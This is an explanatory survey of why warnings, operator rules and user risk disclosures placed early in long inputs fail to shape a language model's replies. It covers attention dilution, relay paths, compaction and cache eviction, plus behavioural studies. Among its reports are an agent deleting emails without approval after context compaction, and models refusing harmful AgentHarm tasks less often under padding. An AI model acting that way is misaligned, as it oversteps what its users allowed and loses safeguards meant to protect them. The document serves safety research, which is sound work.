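# Why safety-relevant information early in a long input fails to reach a language model's decision

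## How information from early in the input reaches a model's decision

A large language model is a program that extends a text, such as a conversation, a set of instructions or a pile of documents, by producing a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some current models accept a million tokens of input, and a warning or prohibition that should govern the reply may appear near the beginning. A propagation failure occurs when such information is in the input, and may even be represented inside the model, but does not affect the output as it should.

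Suppose a user mentions severe kidney disease in the first message of a conversation, then moves on to recipes, a tax form, and a long contract. About 80,000 tokens later, roughly the length of a short novel, the user complains of back pain and asks how much ibuprofen to take. Ibuprofen can further damage diseased kidneys, so a model that recommends the dose on the packet has answered the last message without taking the first into account.

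*Before You Continue* (2026) reports a very similar failure. In one conversation, a patient is due for a tooth extraction under sedation, and the assistant has already said that clear fluids are allowed only until two hours before arrival. After the cutoff, the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended sips. Across 13 models, replies took the earlier rule into account in only 30.5% of cases where the user's plan violated it, although the same models correctly answered 92.4% of direct questions about elapsed time. The longest of these conversations had 21 messages, so the failure does not require a very long input.

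### Which early information matters for safety

Information counts as safety-relevant here if deleting it would change which later replies are acceptable. This definition extends a criterion that *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied to users' standing instructions, where removing the instruction leaves the task the same but changes which behaviour is acceptable.

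The simplest case is an operator's prohibition, such as a company forbidding its assistant to send email outside the company's domain. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) used this example in experiments on seven models. Summarising the conversation history raised violations of such operator rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, by only 6. Models often refuse to violate general norms even when the input contains no rule against it, so the early text matters most where training alone would not produce the right behaviour.

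Unlike an instruction, a user's disclosure of a personal risk doesn't tell the model what to do. The model has to connect it with a later request that doesn't mention it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored real conversations twice, once in isolation and once with the user's health profile in view. About a quarter of those that looked low-risk in isolation were high-risk for that user. The model may also need to keep track of what a user intends to do. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations in which users said they planned to treat themselves, and 61.4% of those that began with a safe reply later turned unsafe.

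Signs of harmful intent change the meaning of what follows. For example, a question about which gym someone uses reads differently after a remark about frightening a former partner. A long document can also contain a hazard, such as a paragraph of dangerous instructions deep in the text. This is mainly a problem for safety classifiers, which are models that label text safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied the problem in six of these classifiers.

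### From tokens to a decision

The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a residual stream, which is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, where what one layer writes persists unless another deletes it.

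Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For every position $j$ a head computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the residual stream there, and for the current position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$. The key determines how well the position matches a query, and the value is what the head will copy. The match is a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

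$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head uses these weights to sum the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, applies one more linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. The sum excludes positions after $i$, so information flows only forward through the text.

In the example, $i$ could be the last token of the ibuprofen question and $j$ the word "kidney" in the first message. If some head forms a query from "ibuprofen" that matches the key at "kidney", that head can carry the disclosure across 80,000 tokens in a single step. The disclosure's share of the attention weights, called its attention mass, tends to shrink as more tokens share the weights. Researchers call this dilution.

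After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the current position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. The decision point is the token position at which the model commits to a behaviour, such as refusing, calling a tool or giving a verdict. Here it is the position where the reply turns towards either a warning or a number of milligrams. It can come after the first word of the reply, since a model that writes out its reasoning before answering may well commit during the reasoning.

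### The direct path and the relay path

A head at the decision point can attend to the disclosure itself (the direct path) or to later tokens that already carry information from it (the relay path). Both names follow Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. For example, if the user asked for a recipe at token 5,000, a head in a lower layer may have copied "kidney disease" into the residual stream at the word "salt", and a head in a higher layer can then read it from there. A head can read other positions only as they stand at its own layer, so it cannot use what an earlier token computes in higher layers, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

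The two routes separate neatly on paper. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, bound the influence of an early token $s$ on a later token $d$ by a product of attention matrices, one per layer. With two layers, whose matrices of attention weights are $A_1$ and $A_2$, the product is

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$$

The entries of $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the pair $(d, s)$ represent the direct path. The corresponding entry of $A_2 A_1$ is $\sum_w A_2(d,w)\,A_1(w,s)$, which adds up the two-step routes through each intermediate token $w$. The token $d$ can give more or less weight to $w$, but it cannot isolate what $w$ absorbed from $s$. These entries bound how much influence is possible, but they do not establish that any particular fact travels along a given route.

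The visible text can also relay information. If the assistant wrote at token 5,000 that someone with kidney disease should limit salt, the input repeats the disclosure much closer to the question. To separate this effect from memory inside the network, Xiang appends the same human-written continuation to two different prompts. Any remaining difference in the residual streams must then come from the prompts.

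Experiments have observed relays over short distances. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. One token determines which item the model should name next, and 16 heads at a later colon retrieve that information. When the researchers blocked those heads' attention to the text, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads in the same layers. This blocking is a form of ablation, which means removing or scaling down a component to see how the output changes. The researchers also used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Replacing only what the relay heads read redirected the answer in 89.0% of cases.

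Relays can also substitute for one another. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied words that span several tokens and found that corrupting all the intermediate tokens of a five-token word at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate corruptions added together. Disabling one relay at a time therefore tends to underestimate the effect of the whole path. Guesses about which tokens serve as relays can also be wrong. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tested whether function words such as prepositions serve this role. Increasing attention to them changed the attention weights as intended, but the effects were null, negative or marginal.

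Some architectures prevent tokens from attending directly to distant text. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a design in which a text token can attend only to nearby tokens and to summary tokens, each of which condenses one chunk of the earlier text. A disclosure 80,000 tokens back could affect the dose only if other tokens carried its information forward.

### Four places where the information can be lost

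Information can be lost at the earliest stage if the model takes in the words of the disclosure but never represents their meaning in a usable form. A user who writes "my eGFR came back at 22" has reported a blood-test estimate that indicates severe kidney disease, but a weak model may not make the connection. It will then give the unsafe dose even when the ibuprofen question comes straight after the disclosure. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activations, should also fail to detect kidney disease at any later position or layer. The probe's failure is weak evidence at most, since the information may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

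Correctly answering a direct question about what illness the user mentioned shows that the model had the information available, but not that it used the information when answering the dose question, because the direct question supplies a cue that the dose question lacks. In *Before You Continue*, 62.1% of correct answers about elapsed time came from scenarios in which the model missed the violation. Stating the elapsed time in the instructions fixed fewer than half of the misses, so the rest must result from a failure that occurs after the model has that information.

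The disclosure may instead be well represented at its own position, but no head at the decision point fetches it, either directly or by relay. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in models that answer questions about images. A question placed before the image changed how the model encoded the image, so the model had represented the question. Yet cutting the answer position's attention to the question in every layer did not lower accuracy. The same cut lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points when the question came after the image, so the model used the direct path only in that arrangement. As Abhinandan and colleagues point out, the cut leaves the relay path open, so it cannot show that the answer position received nothing about the question.

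In the kidney example, this loss shows up when a probe detects the disclosure at the first message but not at the decision point. Patching is a stronger test. The investigator runs a short version of the conversation, in which the model does warn, and copies the activations at its decision point into the long run. If the warning returns, those activations contained what the long run lacked. Activations from any short conversation might alter the reply, so a good control is to patch from a short run without the disclosure.

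A disclosure that does reach the decision point can still be outweighed by other signals. For example, it might raise the logit of a warning from 2 to 4 while the logit of the dose stays at 6. If these are the only two options, the probability of a warning rises from about 2% to about 12%, so the model still gives the dose about 88% of the time. One possible reason, given in *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), is that training includes fewer long-context sequences, which may bias models towards whatever follows from the most recent text.

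Comparing logits with and without the disclosure helps locate the failure. If the disclosure raises the warning's logit but another output still scores higher, other signals outweighed it. If the logit does not change, the information either never arrived or arrived in a form that the later layers did not use. The two inputs should match in length and format so that the comparison does not also measure the effect of length. In *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, Sainath built such a control for logic problems by keeping the prompt's layout and removing only the content of the evidence. Many apparent reasoning failures in that study came from a biased yes-or-no readout at the end, and a simple correction to the decision rule fixed them.

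Probes can show that a signal was present when the model went wrong. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still ended in a harmful answer. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024), Lu, Gao and colleagues hid a target among 100 pairs of random codes. A probe on the last token could identify the target's location almost perfectly at some layer, even when the model then answered wrongly. This result is harder to interpret because the location had evidently reached the decision point, but the content may not have. Lu and colleagues caution against equating the two.

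Finally, the disclosure may no longer be in the input. The software around a model can cut off the oldest part of the input. More often, agent software asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction usually happens when the context window, the most text the model can take in, is 90–95% full. On one programming benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the task's rules. Chen cites practitioners who compact after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. At 80,000 tokens, the kidney disclosure may therefore be intact or have passed through several summaries, depending on a setting that the user never sees.

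To test for this loss, an investigator searches the text the model received, then puts the missing passage back. Chen did this with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed history, but did so in 60% of runs when a summary left the rule out. Restoring the rule to the same summary eliminated the violations. Wang and colleagues found that restoring the rule helped less with an agent that had been told not to delete emails without approval. The agent deleted none before compaction and did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. Restating the order reduced this only to 13. The order was back in the input in those 13 sessions, so its absence cannot fully explain the violations. Perhaps the summary, which in one session had recast the job as deleting emails, outweighed the order.

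Cache eviction is harder to spot because the transcript remains complete. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and some systems save memory by keeping only part of it. *GRKV* (2026) explains that they typically keep the tokens with the highest attention scores. A remark about kidneys is therefore likely to be removed if later tokens haven't attended to it for tens of thousands of tokens. In the one-way eviction schemes that *Make Each Token Count* (2026) considers, the system cannot restore a removed token when the ibuprofen question makes it relevant. The model can no longer attend to the remark directly, but it may still get the information through later tokens that absorbed it before the eviction. To detect the problem, an investigator has to check which token positions the system kept, or rerun the conversation with the full cache and see whether the warning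 reappears.

### Which evidence tests which loss

The most common behavioural method is the needle test, which hides a short relevant passage in long irrelevant text and checks whether the model uses it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, combined this test with ablation. Masking a small set of attention heads that fetch distant content made models miss the hidden passage, while masking random heads had much less effect. Because a needle test usually asks for the hidden passage outright and the ibuprofen question does not, a good needle score is weak evidence that a model would give the warning.

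| Kind of evidence | Use in the kidney example | Loss it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of input and cache | Look for the disclosure in what the model received | Removed |
| Behavioural test | Vary the distance, or restate the disclosure | Removed, if restating it restores the warning; otherwise shows only that some loss occurred |
| Mathematical analysis | Bound the influence that can reach the decision point | Not read; gives limits, not causes |
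| Probe | Try to detect kidney disease at each position and layer | Never represented; not read |
| Attention measurement | Add up the attention mass on the first message | Not read, for the direct path only |
| Logit comparison | Compare the warning's logit with and without the disclosure | Outweighed |
| Ablation | Block the heads that may carry the disclosure | Not read; shows whether a route is in use |
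| Activation patching | Copy activations from a run that produced the warning | Not read; outweighed, if patches at different layers give different results |

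## Behavioural tests of rules and warnings placed far from the decision

Behavioural tests vary a model's input and record its output. They need no access to activations or attention weights, so researchers can run them on commercial models. Their weakness is that lengthening an input changes several things at once, any of which could cause a drop in compliance. The rule ends up further from the decision point, more text competes with it, the added text has content of its own, and in a conversation the model's earlier replies also accumulate.

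### Prohibitions and requirements in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models from eight providers in 4,416 trials. In each trial, the model helps engineers investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it reads a policy file containing three requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user keeps asking the model to continue the investigation, then requests a detailed report on the incident between turn 5 and turn 25. A program checks the report against each rule by matching text.

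The experiment has three arms. In the plain arm, the model has only the conversation and three basic tools. The cloud-tool arm adds the definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The neutral arm replaces these with 20 monitoring-tool definitions that have a similar structure but contain nothing about cloud operations or security.

Gamage recorded compliance with each rule separately for four models. In the plain arm, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke the bullet-point ban only twice in 363 trials and broke no other rule. The table gives the percentage of plain-arm reports that complied at turn 5 and at turn 25.

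| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron Super 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required: opening "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Required: incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Required: closing audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Banned: bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
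| Banned: code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Banned: headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Banned: first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Banned: the word "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all of the decline is in bullet points and, for Mistral Large 3, code blocks. The other three bans still held in at least 87% of reports at turn 25. Compliance with the requirements also varied between models. Qwen 3.5 left out the audit tag in more than half of its reports at both depths, and Nemotron met all three requirements more often late in the conversation than early. The bullet-point ban may have been the hardest to keep because the final request was for a detailed incident report, which lends itself to lists. A longer report also gives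 more chances to break the rule, and Gamage did not correct for length.

### Whether dilution explains the decline

Gamage attributes the decline to the model's attention to the policy file becoming diluted, which eventually lets the model fall back on its usual habits. Consistent with this account, the number of tokens in the input predicted violations across the trials, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction. But Gamage could not measure attention weights, because commercial interfaces do not expose them, and describes the mechanism as a hypothesis in the paper's limitations section.

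The neutral arm provides a partial test of dilution. If only the number of competing tokens mattered, the neutral definitions should do at least as much harm as the cloud-tool definitions, because they averaged 620 tokens each against 482. But the volume of text explained none of the extra violations in Llama 3.3 70B and 38% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The content of the definitions explained the rest. This is evidence against the simple version of dilution, in which every added token takes an equal share of attention. Dilution could still contribute, because attention weights depend on how well each token matches the query, and cloud-tool definitions may match better when the model is debugging a web application.

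Gamage ran the neutral arm on only those two models, and neither has rule-by-rule records. For Mistral Large 3, the only comparison is between the plain and cloud-tool arms. The extra 10,000 tokens lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but at turn 25 compliance was 20% in both arms.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies from its own replies. Every reply that contains the incident number puts it back into the recent text, so the model can copy it from there without returning to turn 2. A reply that obeys a ban contains nothing to copy. If a reply breaks the ban, it becomes a bad example for later turns, as when a bulleted reply at turn 10 is still in view at turn 16. Gamage doubts that copying explains everything, since Nemotron and Mistral Large 3 sometimes dropped requirements that they could have copied, but accepts that the experiment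 cannot separate the two effects. Rewriting the earlier replies so that they all comply, then testing at turn 25, could separate them, but Gamage leaves this to future work.

It is also unclear how far formatting rules can stand in for safety rules. Gamage chose them because safety training does not cover them and a program can check them, and argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal service hostnames". But models may be more likely to follow the hostname rule. Chen's experiments on summarised histories found a similar contrast between operators' own rules and general safety norms. Formatting bans are probably closer to an operator's arbitrary rules than to norms a model would follow unprompted.

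### Restating the rule

If distance causes the failure, repeating the rule close to the decision should fix it. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance drops below 50%, which means at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Gamage claims in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no test of it.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests whether models keep following a rule that the user states only once. The user sets one standing rule, for example that every response must have exactly three bullet points, and then makes ordinary requests without mentioning the rule again. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models 125 times each, at depths of 3 to 12 turns. The models failed 79 of the 875 tests, and restating the rule fully restored compliance in 49 of those cases. In the other 30, the model still did not fully comply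 just after the rule was restated, so distance cannot be the whole explanation for the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 22 of the 30.

Depth had little effect in this study. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. A follow-up tested six of the models on only numerical, formatting and logical rules, and compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. A decline as steep as Mistral Large 3's is therefore far from universal.

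Reminders can also do harm when the user has changed the rule. When Zhu and Yuan used reminders that still contained the old rule, the models enforced the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the reminder reduced that rate to zero. A system that automatically repeats early instructions therefore has to keep track of which ones still apply.

### Refusal rates can rise or fall

Unlike following formatting rules, refusing a harmful request is a behaviour that safety training covers. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in *When Refusals Fail* using AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use simulated tools, together with harmless tasks for comparison. They inserted up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. Padding after the description separates the harmful request from the point where the model starts to act.

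With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. Its abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section describes the rate as halving. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often as the input approached the model's limit.

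These curves reflect the models' general performance as well as their safety. Over the same range, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it also lost most of its ability to carry out the harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in long inputs. A refusal rate is informative only alongside the model's performance on harmless tasks of the same length.

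In a small share of cases, the agent refused only after it had begun the task, when it might already have gathered information or called a tool. Scoring these cases as refusals hides that the request did not affect the decision when it should have.

Models respond safely to harmful requests in long inputs much more often when the harmful purpose is stated outright. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models at 64,000 tokens. On average, the models gave safe responses to 95% of explicit harmful requests, but to only 40–45% of those whose purpose they had to infer.

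### Position in the input

For Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano, padding before the task did less damage than padding after it, so position matters as well as input length. An early study of position, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), reported that models answering questions from several documents used information in the middle of the input less than information at the beginning or end. That pattern would make the start of the input a good place for a warning, so it does not explain why a policy read at turn 2, or a disclosure in the first message, would lose its effect.

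Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, show that the surrounding text can matter more than the position. They placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and filled the rest with maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or encyclopaedia and news prose. At 64,000 tokens with worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end and 8% in the middle. With prose as filler, it scored 2 percentage points higher in the middle than at the end.

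The wrong answers suggest that the models often failed because they answered one of the filler problems instead. Across the first five models tested, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% of the errors at the end. Zhang and colleagues did not test warnings, but by analogy, a model may be more likely to miss one patient's allergy note among similar medical records than among unrelated correspondence.

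Newer models improved only under some conditions. With worked solutions as filler, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 came within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. With unsolved problems as filler, these three and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle position, depending on the model and the length. Unsolved filler problems also make it less clear which problem the user wants solved, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this distraction may account for part of what they call a position effect.

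They also tried adding a second copy of the problem at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, it did so for two of the four models tested, and the other two remained 10 and 12 points short. Each condition had only 50 problems, so gaps of that size could be chance. The extra copy makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more prominent, so its success does not show which of these changes helped.

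### Reciting a rule without following it

Asking a model to repeat a rule it has broken is the simplest way to check whether it still has access to that rule. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) includes recitation of earlier instructions among nine tasks built from about 1,100 conversations. Other tasks include keeping a secret and giving a reminder when a certain condition arises. GPT-4o repeated the instructions word for word in 61% of the recitation tests and came close in most of the others, but in five of the nine tasks its scores fell as conversations grew longer.

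Han concludes that forgetting cannot be the main cause. However, Han tested recitation as a separate task with its own conversations, so GPT-4o may have been able to recite instructions in general and still have forgotten the particular ones it broke. Han also shows two attention maps from Llama 3.2, in which the model gives little weight to the earlier instructions it fails to follow. Both maps show failures, with no successes for comparison, so they cannot establish that low attention was the cause.

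Zhu and Yuan avoid the mismatch by copying the conversation at the point of the test. In one copy the user makes the next request, and in the other the user asks the model to restate the rule, so neither test affects the other. In 70 of the 79 cases where a model broke the rule in the first copy (88.6%), it restated the rule correctly in the second. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 47 of the 79 failures, the share was 84.4%.

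This is good evidence that the rule was still available, but the request to restate it was a cue, so the model may not have retrieved the rule while writing the response that broke it. The scoring may also inflate the count a little, because it treated a response as a failure if it followed the rule but answered the user's request incompletely.

Some of the failures were errors in carrying out a rule the model could still access. At turn 50, models restated numerical rules correctly every time but complied with them in 79.2% of cases. All five violations involved counting something within the response itself, such as its words. A model that aims for 50 words and writes 57 has used the rule but miscounted. Bans on an action, such as sending an email, need no counting, so these errors are weak evidence of how well models follow them.

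### Length does harm even when the model finds the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can find everything it needs performs as well on a long input as on a short one. They split ordinary maths, coding and general-knowledge problems into the evidence and the question, then inserted filler between them. They also gave the model a very simple task, adding up three variables from a list of 50. To check retrieval, they separately asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact copies.

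When filler lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the five models in the study, the losses attributed to length ranged from 13.9% to 85%.

Irrelevant text can distract a model, so Du and colleagues removed the distraction in stages. They first replaced the filler essays with blank spaces. Then, in two models whose weights are public, they masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. With the filler masked, a model attends to the same tokens as in the short version, and only their positions differ. Even so, with 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the addition task fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B's from 66% to 32%.

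Masking stops the additional tokens from competing for attention, which rules out the dilution in Gamage's explanation. Because losses occur even with masking, a decline with length is not in itself evidence of dilution. Du and colleagues link the losses to training, in which models see some positions far more often than others. The models may still read the evidence poorly, since greater distance can change how a head divides its attention among the remaining tokens.

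Another of their experiments kept the distance constant by putting the evidence immediately before the question and the blank spaces ahead of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points in Llama and 17 in Mistral. Distance cannot explain this drop, but dilution could, because the blank spaces could take attention away from the evidence. Masking removes dilution as a cause but not distance. Together, the two experiments suggest that neither distance nor dilution alone accounts for all of the damage.

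The same study tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant passages, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only the recited text and the question. On maths problems at about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had less to recover, gained up to 4 points on question-answering tasks. The new prompt repeats the evidence and also removes the long text around it, so these gains are not comparable with those from adding a reminder to a conversation that stays long.

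These results come from older models, and they were less consistent for the commercial models than for Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 showed no drop in performance on the addition task, and Gemini did better on maths problems when blank spaces were added. Du and colleagues did not check recitation in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite. None of the tasks involved a rule or a warning. Recitation would be harder to apply to the ibuprofen question, because the model would first have to recognise that a remark about kidneys was relevant.

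### Asking the model to report everything

Asking for any important information, without naming it, gives away less than asking the model to restate a rule. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, used this as a control. The study presents the same material under a narrow instruction and an open one. For model $m$ and item $i$, let $R = 1$ if the response reports the hazard and 0 if it does not. The gap is

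$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

and Shin calculates it only over items where $R^{\text{open}} = 1$. This excludes hazards that the model could not recognise in the first place.

The main experiment used 64 short descriptions of scans, each showing a lung nodule and something more urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with dangerous pressure in the chest. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. In a smaller test of three flagship models, GPT-5 never mentioned it under the narrow instruction, although only nine pairs of responses were usable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported it in 96% of cases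 even when told not to mention any other findings.

Shin argues that instruction-following causes the blindness, so it is not a competing explanation when a model asked about a nodule writes only about the nodule. Shin compares this to a well-known psychology experiment in which people told to count basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit because they are following the instruction to count.

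The reply defends the comparison with human behaviour, and an unreported pneumothorax is dangerous whatever the reason. But the reply does not establish where the information was lost. The model may never have retrieved the finding when it wrote the answer, or it may have retrieved it and left it out because the request was narrow. Shin also tested an instruction to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and there, leaving out the pneumothorax is what the user asked for. Determining whether the model retrieved the finding would require evidence from inside the model, such as probes.

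One of Shin's results favours deliberate narrowing. Asking only one question, about the nodule, cut the average response from 1,770 characters to 189 and almost eliminated reports of the urgent finding. With three questions, responses were longer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of its responses. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still left it out, so response length cannot explain every omission.

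Shin varied the instruction and kept the inputs short, but the same control can be used with long inputs. A tester could copy the 80,000-token conversation about kidney disease and, in the copy, replace the ibuprofen question with a request to list anything the user has said that affects which medicines are safe. If the list includes the kidney disease but the answer to the original question ignores it, the model could retrieve the disclosure but didn't use it. Repeating both versions at several lengths would show whether the gap between retrieving the disclosure and using it grows with distance.

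### Reports from deployment

Published experiments tend to cover older models than those in use. Zhu and Yuan's study appeared in October 2026 and covers models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer releases had already replaced. Developers can observe their current models in much longer conversations than most experiments include, though they publish fewer details.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards. Gamage's experiment could only approximate this failure with formatting rules, but OpenAI did not say in the statement how often it happens or what causes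 it.

OpenAI's later update *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour across sensitive conversations in general. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses long conversations directly. In internal tests where earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These percentages measure improvement, so they don't show how often the model still misses the earlier signs.

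The 2026 update also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation into later ones. They work on the same principle as restating a rule, and they depend on another model detecting the warning and recording it correctly. OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

Agents that work for hours or days have a similar problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI did not report whether the models could still recite the instructions they had stopped following.

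## The mathematics of why a distant prompt loses influence

Dilution follows from the fact that a head's attention weights sum to one. If the head gives every token the same score, a passage of $P$ tokens followed by $n$ others has an attention mass of

$$\frac{P}{P+n}$$

A 20-token rule therefore gets about 0.1% of the head's attention when 20,000 tokens follow it, and about 0.01% when 200,000 do.

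Trained heads do not score all tokens equally. Suppose each token in the rule scores $b$ higher than every other token. The softmax then multiplies its weight by $e^b$, and the rule's attention mass becomes

$$\frac{Pe^b}{Pe^b+n}$$

The rule receives half of the attention when $Pe^b = n$, or $b = \ln(n/P)$. The advantage $b$ must be about 6.9 against 20,000 competing tokens and about 9.2 against 200,000, an increase of 2.3 for each tenfold increase in competing text. If $b$ stays at 6.9 while the competing text grows from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens, the rule's share of attention falls from 50% to 9%.

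A head cannot raise this advantage without limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. Standard transformers have such limits because they rescale each vector to a fixed length before computing queries and keys. The problem is specific to softmax, which never gives a token exactly zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses an alternative, α-entmax, that gives low-scoring tokens zero weight. With that function, the advantage a passage needs does not depend on input length.

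The formula assumes all competing tokens have the same score, but a token that scores 3 points above the others takes as much attention as 20 of them, since $e^3 \approx 20$. A disclosure about one patient's kidneys would therefore probably lose more attention to 1,000 tokens about other patients' kidneys than to 1,000 tokens of recipes.

### Instruction drift and split-softmax

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to connect dilution to behaviour in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of the input. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a program scored whether the answer still followed the system prompt, for example by checking that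 it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own prompt as the rounds went on and began to follow the other copy's. The researchers called this instruction drift.

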